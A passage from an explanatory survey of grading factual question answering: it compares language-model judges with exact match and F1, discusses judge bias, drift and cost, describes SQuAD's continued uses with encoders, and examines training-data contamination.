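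2. It pairs each item in the model's list with the most similar item in the reference, judging similarity by shared words and using each item only once.
3. A judge, the open model GPT-OSS-120B, marks each pair correct or incorrect. Any item without a partner counts as incorrect.
4. The program calculates precision, recall and F1 from the items marked correct.

One model listed all four awards that *All Quiet on the Western Front* won and added Best Visual Effects, which the film did not win. The answer's precision was 4/5 and its recall 4/4, so its F1 was 0.89. SQuAD uses the same formula but counts words instead of facts.

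People graded 3,313 list items from 571 answers by three models. The F1 scores from their grades had a correlation of 0.965 with those from the judge's grades. This is not directly comparable with the 0.85 for Qwen, which concerns right-or-wrong verdicts on single answers. Two list scores can differ slightly and still count as close agreement, and wholly wrong lists, which are common on this test, are easy to agree on. Even so, the result is strong evidence that a judge can grade short factual items almost the same way people do.

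Some developers now rely on judges for nearly all their testing. In *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a report on a language model for the European Union's languages, three judges grade every task except translation, and the score is the average of their verdicts. The developers compared this with a program that extracts whatever follows the phrase "the answer is". A person checked 1,200 answers by three models on four tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics.

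| Model and test | Pattern matching | Judges | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, school mathematics | 57.0 | 92.3 | 92.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B, general knowledge | 79.0 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B, general knowledge | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |

Although the answers here were single letters or numbers, pattern matching missed many because the models put them in bold type or in a box. Pattern matching also ranked Gemma above Qwen on general knowledge, even though Qwen was five points better. The judges' scores had a correlation above 0.96 with the person's in every case.

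### Objections to judges

The most serious objection is that automatic judges miss invented details. In the 301-question check, people rejected 86 answers that InstructGPT gave without being shown examples, and 47 of these contained unsupported claims. InstructGPT as a judge accepted 30 of the 47, and BEM accepted 18. GPT-4 accepted nine, so a better judge greatly reduced the problem but did not remove it.

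Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran observe that a judge shown a whole list tends to accept it if most items look plausible, so they grade one item at a time. This solves the problem for lists, but a paragraph of prose isn't divided into items, and a reference answer of two or three words can't be used to check the paragraph's other claims.

A judge can also ignore the reference. When asked for the first chief minister of West Bengal, one system answered Bidhan Chandra Roy. GPT-3.5 accepted this although the reference was Prafulla Chandra Ghosh, and Wang and colleagues suggest that it may have relied on its own knowledge. They found that GPT-3.5 agreed with human judgments 93.6 percent of the time on FiD's short answers but only 69.5 percent of the time on Bing Chat's long ones. On the same long answers, the containment rule agreed with human judgments 82.3 percent of the time, and a second human judge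 agreed with the first 95.5 percent of the time.

A model used as a judge may also favor its own answers. Ho and colleagues counted how often a model accepted its own answer when all six other judges rejected it. Among answers that had failed exact match, this happened 5.8 percent of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and less than 1 percent of the time for three other models. They conclude that the bias is absent on this task, because a reference answer leaves little room for taste. The low figures for three of the models support that, but the Llama figure could mean either that the model favors its own answers or that it judges poorly in general.

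Computation is a smaller obstacle to grading than it used to be. Li and colleagues timed several methods on 10,210 answers. Exact match took 2 seconds, and a matcher of BERT's size took 10 minutes on a graphics processor or 98 minutes without one. Language-model judges are much larger and need more computation, but there are two ways to need less of it. One is to send the judge only the answers that fail exact match, which Ho and colleagues found gives nearly the same scores as judging every answer. The other is to use a smaller judge. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran regraded one model's answers to all 9,045 questions with a 4-billion-parameter judge, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.97 with those of the 120-billion-parameter judge.

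Drift between versions is harder to fix when a company controls the judge model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that no one can fully reproduce their results because OpenAI updates its models frequently. A research group can avoid this problem by downloading a model and keeping the exact version, but the judge's scores still vary a little between runs. When Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran ran their judge five times on the same answers, the overall score of the model being graded changed by less than 0.2 points out of 100, but 10 to 14 percent of individual questions did not get the same score in all five runs.

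Changing the judge can affect a score more than changing the model. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, scored between 34.5 and 36.2 on *ListQA* depending on which of four judges graded its answers. When a single judge graded both models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 were 0.4 points apart. Scores from different judges therefore shouldn't be ranked together, and papers that report scores should name the judge.

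The wording of the judge's prompt made a large difference in 2023. GPT-3.5 agreed with people on 69.5 percent of Bing Chat's answers with the original prompt, 55.6 percent when asked to give reasons, and 80.4 percent when asked to think step by step. Two years later, Qwen 2.5 72B's correlation with human judgments stayed between 0.85 and 0.91 across five prompts.

A strong judge with a checked reference is now clearly better than exact match or F1 for grading short answers that a model writes in its own words. Exact match and F1 are still adequate for systems that copy spans.

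### Where SQuAD still appears

SQuAD is rarely used to test the largest language models, and its remaining uses are more specialized. The English tests in *EuroLLM-22B*, for example, cover general knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and the ability to follow instructions, but do not include SQuAD.

Researchers use SQuAD to compare encoders, models like BERT that turn text into numbers for another program to use and don't write replies. Encoders are small and cheap, and companies use them to search and sort text. Park, Lee and Kang (2026), in *UltraBERT*, trained a new encoder and compared it with older ones on SQuAD 2.0 and other tests. Before each test, every encoder was trained on that test's training questions.

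| Encoder | Parameters | F1 on SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, small version | 110 million | 76.3 |
| ModernBERT | 149 million | 86.7 |
| UltraBERT, small version | 152 million | 89.2 |
| RoBERTa | 355 million | 89.4 |
| Ettin | 395 million | 90.4 |
| UltraBERT, larger version | 380 million | 90.9 |

These models' SQuAD 2.0 scores still span almost 15 points, although the best are now about level with the human F1 of 89.5 from 2018. Exact match and F1 work as intended for them because they select spans, as the systems of 2018 did. Park and colleagues also used SQuAD 2.0 to choose a training method. An encoder learns by guessing words hidden from it, and hiding fewer words raised the score at all three sizes they tried. Scores stopped rising after one to two trillion tokens of training text. The same happened on their other tests, so SQuAD's ceiling can't be the whole explanation.

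Researchers who build systems that store and look up text also use SQuAD. *Structured Memory for Edge Language Models* (2026) describes such a system for small devices and reports exact match and F1 on the version 1.1 development set, calculated with the official script. The researchers chose SQuAD because they had already trained their language model on it, so they tested the system on a familiar kind of data.

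New datasets also still use SQuAD's format. *NCTB-QA* (2026), a set of educational questions in Bangla, keeps exact match, token F1 and full credit for abstaining on questions without an answer. It also keeps the lowercasing step, although the Bangla script has no capitals. It adds BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, for answers that word overlap would misjudge.

SQuAD 2.0 supplies unanswerable questions for recent research by Kirichenko, Nguyen, Zhou and their colleagues on abstaining from answering. Dhara and Sheth used SQuAD passages in 2026 to test how much irrelevant text distracts a model. These experiments use the dataset as a source of questions and passages, and the overall SQuAD score is of little interest.

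### Contamination

A test is contaminated if a model's training data included the test questions or the text that answers them. The model may then score well by recalling answers from memory. SQuAD is at high risk of contamination because its passages come from popular Wikipedia articles and its development questions and answers have been publicly available to download since 2016.

Developers value Wikipedia as training text. *EuroLLM-22B* lists it as high-quality data and uses it in every language the model covers. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran built *ListQA* from Wikipedia tables partly because training on Wikipedia is so common that the choice puts no model at a special disadvantage. Since SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, any large language model has probably trained on some version of most of them.

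A language model may have trained on the text behind a test without having trained on its questions. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers searched GPT-3's training data for long runs of words that also occurred in their tests. The search flagged more than 90 percent of the SQuAD 2.0 items. In every flagged case that they inspected by hand, the training data had the Wikipedia text but not the question and its answer. The model could have learned the background from that text, but it could not have memorized the answers to those questions.

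That result is reassuring only for GPT-3. Training datasets have grown since then, and developers sometimes add benchmark material on purpose. EuroLLM's pretraining data includes the training questions of two mathematics benchmarks on which its developers later tested it. This is ordinary practice, since the test questions are different. But a model pretrained on SQuAD's training questions would learn the crowdworkers' habits, such as how many words they highlight, and would score higher on exact match without reading any better.

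A model trained on Wikipedia cannot necessarily recall it. On *ListQA*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 34.6 from memory and 84.7 when given the right Wikipedia page. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller Google model, rose from 16.0 to 80.5. These gaps are probably larger than they would be on SQuAD, because facts in tables may be harder to remember than facts in sentences. The SelfAware dataset provides rougher evidence, since its answerable questions are mostly SQuAD questions without their passages. GPT-4 answered fewer than half of them correctly, and a model that had memorized SQuAD would have done better.

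If a model can answer only 40 percent of the questions without the passage, its score with the passage still reflects recall as well as reading. Evaluators can address this as Kaushik and Lipton did with the networks of 2018, by asking the same questions without the passage and reporting both scores.

The hidden test set is better protected than the development set. Its passages are on Wikipedia, but a model can't have learned the crowdworkers' answers from the web. However, researchers have stopped using the test set.
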